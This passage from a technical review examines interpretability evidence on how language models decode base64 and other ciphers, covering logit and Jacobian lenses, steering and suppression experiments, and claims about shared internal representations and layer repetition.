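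When a model fails to assemble a word from its tokens, its predictions change. When Llama 2 receives "advanced" as "ad" + "vanced", it predicts continuations like "technology", as it does for the intact word. When it receives "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of a new word.

The two groups disagree about how the network combines the pieces of a word. Kaplan and colleagues think it retrieves the whole word from a store in its weights, although they call this store "soft" because several vectors can contribute to one word. Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled up the output of the part of the network that combines the pieces. The match with the intact word improved smoothly, so they conclude that the network doesn't look words up as separate entries. If they are right, even ordinary spelling doesn't work like a table, and the choice between arithmetic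 and a table may also be too simple for base64.

### Encoded words as another spelling

The same machinery could read encoded words without a special procedure for base64. Suppose a tokenizer splits `dmFu`, the encoding of "van", into `dm` and `Fu`. Attention could bring `dm` to the position of `Fu`, and the rest of the layer could combine the two into a vector for "van", as it combines "po" and "or" into "poor". The network would then treat `dmFu` as another spelling of the word. The results with typing errors make this more plausible because they show that a model can map an unusual token sequence to a familiar word.

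Base64 would make the job harder in two ways. In plain English text, a word's last token ends where the word ends, but a base64 token that completes one word may also contain bits of the next. Each word also has three base64 spellings, and the rarer ones might be missing from the model's vocabulary.

Word assembly also can't explain all of the decoding that large models do, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded many random strings perfectly, and random strings contain no words to assemble. At most, it explains how models read common encoded words. Kaplan and colleagues worked only with English, as did Busigin and Pinter, so it is an open question whether word assembly happens with base64 at all.

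### Ten ciphers in small open models

In the 2025 workshop paper *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Gross, Kaya and colleagues looked inside three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters as they worked with ciphers, including base64. They also measured the accuracy of GPT-5, whose layers outsiders can't inspect.

The tests used 15 common words, such as "water", "table" and "machine", each a single token in plain English. In the translation task, the prompt contained the word and the model had to write it in the cipher. In the dictionary task, the prompt contained a short definition instead of the word, so the model had to work out the word and encode it. Every prompt included two or three solved examples and an instruction to output only the answer.

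These are the numbers of exactly correct answers out of 30 for each cipher, with both tasks together:

| Cipher | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak | 12 | 24 | 13 | 30 |
| Pig Latin | 6 | 13 | 8 | 29 |
| Base64 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 30 |
| Caesar (shift of 3) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Morse code | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Atbash | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
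| ROT-13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Rail Fence | 2 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Vigenère | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30 |

(Leetspeak replaces some letters with similar-looking digits, so "water" becomes "w4t3r". Pig Latin moves letters from the start of a word to the end. Rail Fence writes the letters in a zigzag and reads them off row by row.)

The scores measure only how well the models write ciphers, because both tasks require encoded output. Gross and colleagues note that Llama and Gemma often missed by only one or two characters, which still counted as a failure.

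Gemma got 16 answers right in base64 but none in ROT-13 or the Caesar cipher, which is odd because those two are much simpler to compute. At least one of the 16 must come from the dictionary task, since there were only 15 translation prompts. Memorisation would explain the pattern. A word that stands alone always starts at offset 0, so each of these lower-case words has exactly one base64 spelling, and a model could have memorised `d2F0ZXI=` for "water" from tutorials. Prompts with random strings, or with words at other offsets, would have tested this explanation.

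### Where the plain word appears

Gross and colleagues then applied the logit lens to prompts that the models had answered correctly. Llama has 32 layers, Qwen 36 and Gemma 42. These are the layers at which each stage became readable:

| Model and task | Plain word | Word in pieces | Encoded characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, "water" into Leetspeak | 22–24 | from 28 | 31–32 |
| Qwen, definition into Leetspeak | 32 | 34–35 | 35–36 |
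| Gemma, definition into Leetspeak | 33 | (not given) | 40 |
| Gemma, English into base64 | never | never | directly |

As Llama predicts the first character of "w4t3r", the lens shows "water" and then "wat", "wa" and "w" in successive layers. For the second character, it shows "ate" and then "4". The model seems to find the whole word first, shorten it to the part it needs, and replace the letter with a digit only at the end.

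The dictionary task is better evidence for this order than the translation task. When the prompt contains "water", the "water" found in the middle layers may just be copied from the input. When the prompt contains only a definition and the answer is in a cipher, the plain word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the network must have produced it as an intermediate step.

Still, the pattern comes mainly from Leetspeak, which is barely a cipher. "w4t3r" keeps three of its five letters in place, and such spellings are common online. On the real substitution ciphers, Llama and Gemma got nothing right, so only Qwen had correct answers to examine. For ROT-13, *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports logit-lens readings from a larger model trained for the study to reason in the cipher.

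Base64 was the exception. When Gemma encoded a word in base64, the lens never showed the plain word or its pieces, and the first two encoded characters appeared directly. When Gemma decoded base64 into English, the lens showed English words from layer 37 but the correct one only at layer 40, two layers before the end. Gross and colleagues describe this as having no internal processing before layer 37.

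The last few layers can't easily do all the work of turning `d2F0ZXI=` into "water". The first steps could be present in earlier layers in a form that the logit lens reads poorly. The word may also have been readable at the position of the encoded string rather than where the answer begins. Kaplan and colleagues found assembled words in much earlier layers because they looked at the last piece of the word and compared it with the model's input vectors. The same method would work on an encoded string.

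When Gemma encodes a word, the lens might show nothing for a simpler reason. If Gemma has memorised the encoded form of "water", it doesn't need to split the word into letters. Even if it calculates the encoding, it needs only the "w" and half of the bits of the "a" to produce the first two characters, `d2`. The missing stages therefore don't show whether Gemma recalls or calculates.

### Pushing a model towards a cipher

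The logit lens only reads hidden states, so Gross and colleagues also tried to change them. They took the average difference between the hidden states for encoded and plain versions of the same texts. Adding this difference to a model's hidden states, a method called steering, should make the model write in the cipher without being asked.

They built such vectors for Leetspeak and for Caesar shifts of 7, 13 (ROT-13) and 21, and added them at layers 7 to 14. With the ROT-13 vector, Llama 3.1 8B often answered in natural languages instead, including Swahili, Welsh and Somali. With the vectors for shifts of 7 and 21, Llama 3.2 3B often used the more common shifts of 13 and 3 instead. They also averaged the models' representations of 45 prompts for each of the ten ciphers and 16 languages. The ciphers clustered together, near some less common languages such as Inupiaq and Amharic.

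Gross and colleagues take this as a sign that models represent ciphers somewhat like languages. A more mundane explanation is that the difference between ROT-13 and English contains a large component for "not English". Adding it would push the model away from English, and a model that can't write ROT-13 reliably would write something else that isn't English. The cluster could likewise reflect how unusual the text is compared with the model's training data.

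The steering experiments also did not test base64, since the study included no vector for it. Gemma was the only open model in the study that wrote much correct base64, but steering had little effect on it at normal strengths and made its output mostly random at high ones.

### A lens for content that the model uses later

The logit lens is particularly weak on encoded questions because it compares each hidden state with the model's next output. While the model is reading the question, the next token is usually another piece of base64, so the lens tends to show that. The decoded content becomes useful only later, when the model answers. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, also takes later outputs into account.

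To build it, the researchers measure how a small change in one layer's hidden state changes the last layer's hidden state, at the same position and at all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. They average it over positions and over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_last(t′) / ∂h(t), for all positions t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the hidden state at position t in the chosen layer. The lens multiplies a hidden state by J and then applies the logit lens to the result.

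The multiplication matters when a layer stores a concept in a different direction from the last layer. For example, if the last layer represents "spider" as (1, 0) and a middle layer represents it as (0, 1), the logit lens wouldn't reveal the word in the middle layer, but multiplying by J would turn (0, 1) into (1, 0) before decoding. Averaging over many texts keeps a direction's general effects and cancels those specific to a single text.

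In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Jacobian lens recovered known intermediate steps more often than the logit lens on all six sets of prompts. The improvement was small for two-step factual questions and large for prompts with typing errors or in other languages. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that most of the measured advantage comes from including later positions. Versions of the lens that looked at only one position did just slightly better than the logit lens. The advantage from later positions is encouraging for base64, where the model has to hold the content until it answers.

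The lens is also limited because each of its directions belongs to one token, so "photosynthesis" shows up only as "phot". An encoded question with long or rare words would be hard to read with the lens even if the model had decoded it perfectly.

### Why the first third is hard to read

Anthropic's researchers give two possible reasons for the noise in roughly the first third of the network. The early layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words. Or they may contain it in a form the lens can't read, because a single averaged matrix is a crude summary of all the later layers.

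One experiment suggests that the model's processing changes at about the depth where the noise ends. The researchers replaced the starting vector of a country name with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In the early layers, the hidden state varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it settled on one country or the other. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so the boundary isn't simply an artefact of the lens.

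But the word-assembly experiments show that an early hidden state can contain a word's identity before a lens shows it. When hidden states from layers 5 to 7 of Llama 2 7B, about a fifth of the way through, were inserted back into the model, it could write out the whole word. However, Llama 2 7B is a different and much weaker model, and it could process the inserted hidden state through all its layers again.

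If models assemble base64-encoded words as they assemble English ones, they do it mostly in the layers where the Jacobian lens shows noise. So if the lens doesn't show a decoded word in those layers, that isn't evidence that the model decodes it later.

### Suppressing the content during Caesar decoding

In the same Anthropic study, researchers tested whether models need such content to decode a cipher. At every token position across a band of layers, they removed the ten most active Jacobian-lens directions from the hidden state. They left in place the directions for any token among the unmodified model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the intervention targeted content for later use rather than the word the model was about to write. They used three strengths of the intervention, each covering a different range of layers.

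They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks, including decoding Caesar ciphers. It scored well below an unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on the ciphers. Its scores fell just as clearly on translation, analogies, summaries, trivia questions, sonnets and questions that need two steps of reasoning.

Even under the strongest version, the model could still answer multiple-choice questions, pick the odd one out, judge whether a text was positive or negative and whether a sentence was grammatical, and find an answer in a given passage. Performance on mathematical word problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own output.

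This is better evidence than a lens reading because the intervention changed the model's performance. It shows that decoding a Caesar cipher depends on content that the lens can identify. But the intervention may have removed the decoded letters, the size of the shift or information about the instructions, and it also damaged sonnets, so its effect isn't specific to ciphers.

In a more precise experiment from the same study, the researchers replaced a single concept. On a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They report no such swap for a word decoded from a cipher.

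Base64 also may not behave like the Caesar cipher, because a model can use information that never appears in the lens. When Claude continues text of a fixed width, it breaks lines in about the right place, yet no character count appears in the lens, and changing the count in the lens directions has no effect. When someone asks for the count, it appears in the lens and the same change alters the answer. A well-practised conversion from base64 to letters might work like the line breaks, without appearing in the lens, while a rare cipher needs the more flexible process that does appear there. Running the suppression test on base64 would show whether the conversion works this way.

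### Replications outside Anthropic

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B that used a lens built from only 25 texts. The lens recovered intermediate steps in other languages and in words with typing errors. The experiments on rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model is weaker or the replication had mistakes. In the two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, which the review attributes to the questions being too easy.

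*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeats the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This is just one prompt, but a five-layer difference could change where a researcher concludes that a model decodes base64.

*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026), a more systematic study, gives reason for caution about what the lens leaves out. It examined two open models as they reasoned about how to move through a grid, and tried to predict the model's next move from a hidden state. In GPT-OSS-20B, the move that the lens rated highest was correct 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A simple classifier trained on hidden states from the same layer reached 80%. The lens helped find the positions where the information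 was easiest to extract, but it couldn't extract the information by itself.

The same could be true of base64. A researcher might use the lens to find promising positions in an encoded string, then train a classifier to identify the plain word there. If the classifier succeeded where the lens showed nothing, Gemma's apparent jump from base64 to English at layer 37 would need another explanation.

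None of these replications involves a cipher, so the Caesar result rests on Anthropic's own experiment.

### How much of the path is known

Tracing a full circuit would mean identifying the parts of the network that perform each step and showing, by intervening on them, how one step feeds the next. Nobody appears to have done this for base64. The separate results cover a few stretches of the path:

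| Step | Best evidence | Does an intervention support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling a plain word from pieces | Busigin and Pinter | Yes, for English |
| Finding a plain word before encoding it | Gross and colleagues, mainly for Leetspeak | No |
| Using intermediate content to decode a cipher | Anthropic's suppression test, for the Caesar cipher | Yes, but not for particular words |
| Converting base64 characters into letters | Models' correct answers | No |

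Even for simple arithmetic, the Jacobian lens gives only a partial circuit. Anthropic's researchers used it to draw a graph of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The graph shows 21, then 42, then 49, and replacing one of these numbers with another changes the answer accordingly. But 21 appears already calculated, and replacing the 4 or the 17 has essentially no effect, so the first addition must happen in a part of the hidden state that the lens doesn't label. Most of the influence on the answer comes through these unlabeled parts.

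If a network converts base64 by calculating with character values, those calculations may be just as hard to see, but the last step of encoding could be easier to find. Anthropic's researchers describe components that respond to the idea of water together with French text and promote "eau", the French word for it. A base64 counterpart would respond to "water" together with encoded text and promote `d2`. Finding one would show that the model goes from a whole word to its encoded form, at least for common words.

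The most promising way to study reading is to repeat Busigin and Pinter's experiment with encoded words. `dmFu` ("van") and `ZmFu` ("fan") both end in `Fu`. In a model that can read both and splits them after the second character, a researcher could copy the early attention output at `Fu` from the first run into the second. If the later hidden state then moved from "fan" towards "van", attention would have carried the missing bits from `dm`. `ZmFu` and `ZmFy` ("far") share their first half, so they would test the part of the layer that combines the two halves. Repeating both tests with random letters would show whether the network assembles known words or decodes any string.

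## The claim that early layers translate base64 into a common format

The proposed experiment with `dmFu` and `ZmFu` would examine one step in reading one word. David Noel Ng has a much broader theory that a model reads base64 the same way it reads French or Chinese. He thinks the early layers translate the input into an internal format that is the same for every language and notation. The middle layers then reason in that format, and the late layers translate the result back into the form needed for the answer.

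Ng published this hypothesis in March 2026, in the blog post with the encoded question about France. He also discussed it on the forum Hacker News, under his username, in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (dnhkng, 2026). Ng acknowledges that similar ideas already existed in academic research on multilingual models.

If early layers translate base64 into a common format, an encoded question should have nearly the same hidden states in the middle layers as its plain version. Two different questions should have clearly different hidden states there, even if both are in base64. The second prediction matters because a model that represented all questions in nearly the same way would satisfy the first without reading the base64.

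### From encoded chats to a merged model

Ng's first clue was that he could chat with models in base64. He expected them to fail because he assumed they had seen almost no ordinary conversations in base64 during training. Readers of the forum discussion doubted that assumption. One pointed out that badly processed email archives contain encoded conversations. The essayist Gwern Branwen added that people store all kinds of text in base64, including whole web pages, deliberately and by mistake.

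Ng accepted this but thought it supported his main point. He argued that a model that has learned base64 from such scraps must have learned to convert it into a form that its usual reasoning can work with. Otherwise the model would need a complete parallel structure just for base64, which he found implausible because models behave the same way in encoded chats as in ordinary ones.

Models see far too little encoded text to learn geography or arithmetic from it again, which is a good argument against a complete second copy of the model's knowledge. But a model could read base64 without either a second copy or a translator confined to the early layers. It could pick out a few familiar words and guess the rest of the question. It could also convert the text gradually over most of its layers, or only shortly before it writes the answer. When Gemma 2 9B decoded base64 words, for example, the logit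 lens showed the correct English word only at layer 40 of 42.

The other clue was Goliath-120b, which a hobbyist known as Alpindale assembled in late 2023 from two fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Goliath alternates between blocks of about 16 layers from the two models. The blocks overlap, so a hidden state leaving one block enters the other model at an earlier layer than the one it just left. No layer had received such input in training. Ng was astonished that the result produced coherent text.

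He concluded that layers are much more interchangeable than anyone had reason to expect, and that the middle ones must share an internal language. He also suspected from the size of Goliath's blocks that the translating parts at the start and end of the model are each less than 16 layers deep.

Goliath is evidence that layers can process one another's output, but it doesn't show whether English and base64 end up in the same form. A model could use different directions for English and base64 in every layer and still work after its layers were rearranged, as long as all the layers used the same two sets of directions.

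### One sentence in English, Mandarin and base64

Evan Maunder made a more direct comparison, which Ng presented in his second post. Maunder gave a model the same sentence in English, Mandarin and base64 and measured the cosine similarity between the three versions' hidden states at each layer. The hidden states became more similar over the early layers, stayed very similar through the middle layers and became less similar again near the end, as the three-phase hypothesis predicts.

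Without centring, however, high similarity is weak evidence. Suppose that two hidden states share an irrelevant component of length 10, and that each also has a part of length 1 that represents its content. If the contents are unrelated, these two parts are perpendicular, and the cosine similarity is:

(10 × 10 + 0) / (√101 × √101) = 100/101 ≈ 0.99

Without the shared component, the similarity is 0. A score of 0.99 can therefore come from two sentences with nothing in common.

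Centring, or subtracting the average hidden state, would normally solve this problem, but it doesn't work with only three versions of one sentence. Their average contains the sentence's meaning as well as the irrelevant shared component, so subtracting it removes both and leaves only the differences between the English, Mandarin and base64 versions. If the three remainders have equal lengths, the average cosine similarity between them is always −1/2, whether or not the model understood the sentence. Estimating the irrelevant component requires hidden states from many different sentences.

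A base64 sentence usually has more tokens than the English original, so their hidden states don't match one to one. One common solution is to average the hidden states across all positions in each version, but this can raise the similarity further. If the content parts in the example vary at random from token to token, averaging over 16 tokens shrinks them from a length of 1 to about 1/4, while the shared component keeps its length of 10. The similarity of two unrelated sentences then rises from 0.99 to more than 0.999.

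Maunder's comparison did not include the simplest control, a second base64 sentence about something else. If the first encoded sentence is much closer to its own English version than to the other encoded sentence, the model has recovered at least some of its content. If the two encoded sentences are closer to each other, the model may only have recognised the format.

### Sixty-four sentences in eight languages

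Ng's follow-up in *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* (Ng, 2026) added different content but left out base64. The title refers to the idea that people's language shapes their thought. The follow-up used eight sentences on subjects such as science, cooking and law, including "Photosynthesis converts light energy into chemical energy stored in glucose." Each sentence appeared in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Russian and Hindi, which made 64 versions and 2,016 pairs.

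Ng fed them to Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 64 layers, and calculated how similar the hidden states of every pair were at every layer. If a model mainly organises its hidden states by language, those for two Hindi sentences on different subjects should be more similar than those for a Hindi and a Japanese sentence about photosynthesis. If it mainly organises them by content, the two photosynthesis sentences should be the more similar pair.

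These are the average similarities Ng gives, with a rough estimate of what they would be after centring:

| Type of pair | Pairs | Average similarity | Estimate after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, different languages | 224 | 0.902 | 0.36 |
| Same language, different content | 224 | 0.891 | 0.29 |
| Different language and content | 1,568 | 0.829 | −0.11 |

Ng's second post gives the averages as raw similarities, while the later post on Sapir-Whorf labels them as centred. The second post must be right, because Ng's figures average 0.844 over all pairs. Centred vectors add up to zero, so 64 of them with roughly equal lengths would have an average similarity of about −1/63, or −0.016.

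The estimates in the last column come from a simple formula:

centred similarity ≈ (raw similarity − 0.846) / (1 − 0.846)

Here 0.846 is the average over all pairings, including each sentence with itself. The formula treats the averages as if they came from a single layer and all the vectors had the same length, so the results are approximate. Still, two translations of a sentence no longer look almost identical, as they did in the raw figures, and pairs with nothing in common now stand out clearly from the rest.

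The estimates also show that two sentences in the same language are nearly as similar as two sentences with the same content. The averages probably include the first and last layers, where language matters most, so a comparison by layer is more informative.

Ng also plotted centred similarities for each layer. The curves swing widely over the first five or so layers. From about layer 10 to layer 45, translations of the same sentence are more similar than different sentences in the same language. After that, language affects similarity more again as the model approaches its output. Ng found the same broad pattern in MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B, which have between 36 and 92 layers and come from different companies. He later extended the comparison to a fifth model.

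He also made two-dimensional maps of the 64 sentences with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which points vary most. The points form eight groups by language in the early layers, eight groups by subject in the middle layers, and groups by language again in the late layers. These maps are stronger evidence than the raw averages because the method normally subtracts the average before finding these directions. But each map shows only two directions out of thousands, so information about language could remain in the others.

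The middle layers must keep the input's language in some form, even if it contributes less to the hidden state than the content does. Ng writes that these layers dissolve the very idea of a language and that the last ones rebuild it, but the late layers receive only what the middle layers pass on. If the middle layers had erased the language of a Hindi question at every position, the late layers would have nothing to indicate that the answer should be in Hindi. Likewise, a model that answers a base64-encoded question in base64 without being told to must carry information about the format through its middle layers.

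### Same subject or same meaning?

The eight sentences are about very different subjects, so a model could group them correctly by recognising only the subject of each. The words for onions, carrots and soup identify the cooking sentence in any language. To answer a question, a model needs much more detail. "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of Italy?" are about the same subject, but a model that represented them in the same way would get one of them wrong.

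A harder test would compare translations of a sentence, such as "Vaccination trains the immune system", with a near miss, such as "The immune system resists vaccination". If the hidden state for a Hindi translation were closer to that of the correct English sentence than to that of the near miss, it would have to contain more than the topic. Ng proposes a related test with ambiguous words, such as the bank of a river and a bank that raises interest rates. He calls the 64 sentences a proof of concept and wants to repeat the experiment on much larger collections of translations.

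Ng also discusses the objection that models are trained on many human translations. Representing an English sentence and its French translation in the same way helps a model predict the French when it follows the English. The shared representation would still be real, but it might depend on training with many such pairs. The closest equivalent for base64 is tutorials that print a text next to its encoding, which are far rarer than translations between major languages.

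### Code and formulas

To find out whether the pattern extends beyond human languages, Ng compared English descriptions with Python code and LaTeX, a notation for mathematical formulas. He chose 12 topics, such as kinetic energy and compound interest, and wrote each one in all three. This gave 36 items and 630 pairs, only 36 of which shared a topic. The Python code for kinetic energy is `0.5 * m * v ** 2`, and the LaTeX formula is `E_k = \frac{1}{2} m v^2`. Ng kept the variable names short so that the model couldn't simply read "mass" or "velocity" in the code.

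The format mattered much more here than it did with human languages. In the first ten layers, centred similarity rose above 0.6 for different topics in the same format and fell below −0.2 for the same topic in different formats. The curves didn't cross until about layer 25. Ng calls the result "unambiguous", but same-topic pairs were more similar only between about layers 27 and 33, and only slightly. After layer 52, same-format pairs were again clearly more similar.

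Some of the similarity could also come from shared characters. The code and the formula for kinetic energy both contain `m`, `v` and `2`, although Ng writes that the formats share essentially no surface features. The LaTeX formula for the GDP deflator, a measure of inflation, contains the words "nominal" and "real", which are also in the English description. Ng could measure this effect by renaming the variables in the code, for example from `m` and `v` to `a` and `b`, and repeating the comparison.

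Ng thinks this test also answers the objection about translations, since training material almost certainly didn't align code with formulas. That seems too confident, because physics textbooks and websites routinely print a formula next to a sentence that explains it, and programming tutorials often do the same with code.

The results give some reason to expect that models convert base64 into a common format, but they also suggest that models may convert an unusual format less fully than a human language. Python and LaTeX still dominated the hidden states a third of the way through the model, even though training data contains far more readable Python and LaTeX than encoded sentences.

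### The missing test on base64

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from human languages, although the hypothesis began with base64. None of Ng's 100 sentences, functions and formulas is in base64. The only base64 text in the comparisons is Maunder's single sentence, and no one compared it with base64 text on a different subject.

It would be easy to fill this gap. A researcher could take Ng's eight English sentences, encode each one and compare the hidden states of all 16 texts. These are the pairs and what they would show:

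| Type of pair | Pairs | Expected if the model only recognises base64 | Expected if it translates base64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence and its own encoding | 8 | low | high |
| Two different encoded sentences | 28 | high | lower |
| A sentence and the encoding of another | 56 | low | low |

(The remaining 28 pairs are of two different plain sentences.)

Adding one or two characters at the start of each sentence would shift how the text divides into base64's three-byte groups, which would change nearly the whole encoding. If the encoded versions still matched the same English sentence, the model must be doing more than recognising one familiar string. Encoding sentences on the same subject with slightly different meanings could then show whether the model had recovered the exact meaning or only the subject.

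Qwen3.5-27B may be a suitable model for testing this claim. A reader of Ng's forum post tried the base64 question on a local copy without tools and reported that it worked. Ng already has the hidden-state measurements for this model in eight languages, so he would only need to add the encoded versions. A positive result would still be a correlation, but patching hidden states from encoded questions into plain ones would show whether the model uses the shared representation.

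### Running seven layers twice

Ng's other evidence comes from running some of a model's layers twice. He reasoned that if the middle layers all work in the same format, a model could repeat some of them to do more reasoning. He tried this on Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers. The hidden states pass through layers 0 to 51, then through layers 45 to 51 again, and then through the remaining layers. This makes 87 steps instead of 80, but Ng didn't change any of the model's weights or train it further.

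The modified model reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models by the company Hugging Face, which has since closed it to new entries. These are the relative changes in its scores on the six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | +17.72% |
| MATH Level 5 | competition mathematics | +8.16% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | +2.58% |
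| BBH | a mixture of difficult tasks | +2.51% |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | +0.31% |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | −2.05% |

Ng claimed in the forum announcement that scores improved on all the benchmarks, but IFEval got worse. The large percentage gain on MuSR also looks less impressive in points, since the score rose from 20.15 to 23.72. MuSR has only about 750 questions, so that increase represents at most 27 more correct answers. The average score over the six benchmarks rose by 2.61%.

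Ng used much smaller tests to choose the seven layers. He tried blocks with different start and end points on 16-question probes of mental arithmetic and emotional understanding. The arithmetic questions required an immediate answer to a difficult calculation, such as a large cube root. Models often left off the last digit or swapped two digits in an otherwise correct answer, so Ng gave partial credit. He drew heatmaps to show which blocks helped.

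Ng reports that repeating a single layer or too few layers did nothing, and that repeating too many made the model worse. He concludes that training creates functional units, which he compares to organs, and that a model benefits only from repeating a whole unit. This would also explain why the best block for arithmetic wasn't the best for emotional understanding.

In his second post, he reports that repeating middle layers also improves newer models, including Qwen3.5-27B. He argues that the layers worth repeating are exactly those where the internal representation depends more on content than on language. If a layer receives and produces the same internal format, its output can be fed back in without disrupting the model. The format is still changing in the early and late layers, so repeating them makes the model worse.

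The match is looser than "exactly" suggests. In Qwen3.5-27B, content outweighed language over about 35 of the 64 layers, whereas the block that helped when repeated in Qwen2-72B was only seven of 80 layers. A common format could explain why repeating a middle block doesn't break the model, but not why repeating seven layers helps when repeating longer blocks in the same region doesn't. To explain that, Ng also needs the idea of organs, which doesn't depend on whether the model represents English and base64 in the same way.

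### Why neighbouring layers are compatible

There is a simpler explanation for why models tolerate such changes. It follows from the way each layer updates the hidden state:

new hidden state = x + f(x)

Here x is the hidden state entering the layer, and f(x) is the layer's update. The path that carries x past the layer is a residual connection. Because x passes through unchanged, a direction that means something at one layer tends to keep that meaning at the next. One reader of Ng's forum post called these connections "absolutely necessary" for merges like Goliath. Without them, nothing would lead later layers to use the same directions as earlier ones.

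Gwern Branwen made a related point in the discussion. Researchers have known since at least 2015, from work on image-recognition networks with residual connections, that they can remove or add layers without breaking a network. Many layers in these networks make small, optional improvements to the same representation. The design therefore makes neighbouring layers compatible in general, and would do so even in a model trained on only one language.

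Deep layers also tend to change the direction of the hidden state only slightly. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando, 2025) found that the cosine similarity between hidden states in successive layers increases with depth. Another reader of Ng's post cited *The Curse of Depth* (2025), which describes how deep layers in a common type of transformer pass on their input almost unchanged. If a layer adds a perpendicular update one tenth as long as the hidden state, the cosine similarity between its input and output is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995, so running such a layer again is unlikely to do much harm.

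It could even help without any extra thinking. If the first pass changes the hidden state only a little, the second pass adds nearly the same update, and the result is approximately:

x + f(x) + f(x + f(x)) ≈ x + 2f(x)

Repeating a block would then mostly strengthen whatever the block already adds. One could test this by running the seven layers once, doubling their combined update and comparing the scores with Ng's. If the scores were the same, the improvement could be explained without a second round of reasoning. If repeating the layers worked better than doubling their update, that would support Ng's account.

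*Transformer Dynamics* also reports that hidden states change fastest in the final third of the network, even though successive states point in increasingly similar directions. This can happen if the vectors get longer, because a large update turns a long vector only slightly. A cosine similarity close to 1 between successive states therefore doesn't show that a layer is inactive or unimportant.

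### Searching thousands of blocks

An 80-layer model has 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 possible blocks of consecutive layers, so some will do well on a short test by luck. Suppose that repeating a block made no difference and every version of the model had an even chance of answering each of 16 questions correctly. The chance of a version getting at least 14 right would be 137 in 65,536, or about 0.2%, so about seven of the 3,240 versions would do that well on average.

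Ng gives partial credit in his probes, which makes them more informative than this, and his heatmaps show whole regions of good blocks instead of isolated ones. But neighbouring blocks share most of their layers, so if one does well by chance, the others are likely to as well.

The leaderboard results are better evidence than the probe scores because Ng didn't use the leaderboard's benchmarks to choose the block. Luck in the search might explain a high score on the probes, but it can't directly explain gains on different questions. A leaderboard comparison with other blocks is still missing. If several randomly chosen blocks of seven middle layers did almost as well on the leaderboard, there would be little reason to think that layers 45 to 51 form a special unit.

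In later work, Ng also repeated several blocks in the same model. This created too many combinations to test, so he trained a separate program to predict which ones would work. This is a sensible way to find a good model, but it makes it even more important to test the model on new questions.

### A reader's mixed replication

One reader of Ng's forum post tried layer repetition on an 80-layer model with a small set of questions, some of them written by an AI. The second row below adds seven layers, as Ng did. The third is the reader's own version, which runs layers 48 to 53 two extra times:

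| Version | Layers run | Overall | Maths | Reasoning | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 0.539 | 0.585 | 0.636 | 0.350 |
| Ng's block | 87 | 0.545 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.272 |
| Reader's block | 92 | 0.774 | 0.846 | 0.821 | 0.600 |

Ng welcomed this as a replication, but his own block barely changed the overall score. It raised scores on maths and lowered them on reasoning and word problems. The reader's block did far better, but the reader said that the questions were not "a real dataset" and had tried many configurations, so part of the large gain could come from picking the best result.

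The reader also ran the block's layers in reverse order and found that it made little difference. If this holds up, it counts against the idea that the block is an organ that has to work as a whole. Reversing the order should disrupt a sequence of steps that each depend on the one before, but it might not disrupt layers that each make a small, largely independent improvement.

### Deleting and swapping layers

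More systematic experiments support both the robustness of the middle layers and a division into stages. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs: Stages of Inference?*, a 2024 paper, proposes four stages. The researchers deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones and measured how often the model still made the same predictions. Without retraining, models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust.

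In the first stage, detokenization, the model assembles tokens into words. In the second, it builds features that represent the things and tasks in the text. Around the middle of the network, it begins to turn these features into predictions of the next token. In the last stage, it sharpens the predictions by removing features that are no longer useful.

These stages partly fit Ng's account. In both accounts, the first layers have a special job, the middle layers tolerate changes and the last layers prepare the output. But the four-stage account doesn't require a universal format, since detokenization would happen even in a model that knew only English. It also has preparation of the next token starting around halfway through, where Ng still places reasoning.

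The same kind of experiment could test the base64 part of Ng's hypothesis. A researcher could delete one early layer at a time and measure how well the model answers the same questions in plain English and in base64. If some layers mattered much more for the encoded questions, those layers would be good candidates for the translator Ng describes. If the damage were spread over the whole network, the model would probably be decoding base64 more gradually. Ordinary text with random token splits would be a useful control, because the early layers also have to put its words back together.

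## Shared meaning across languages, code, speech and images

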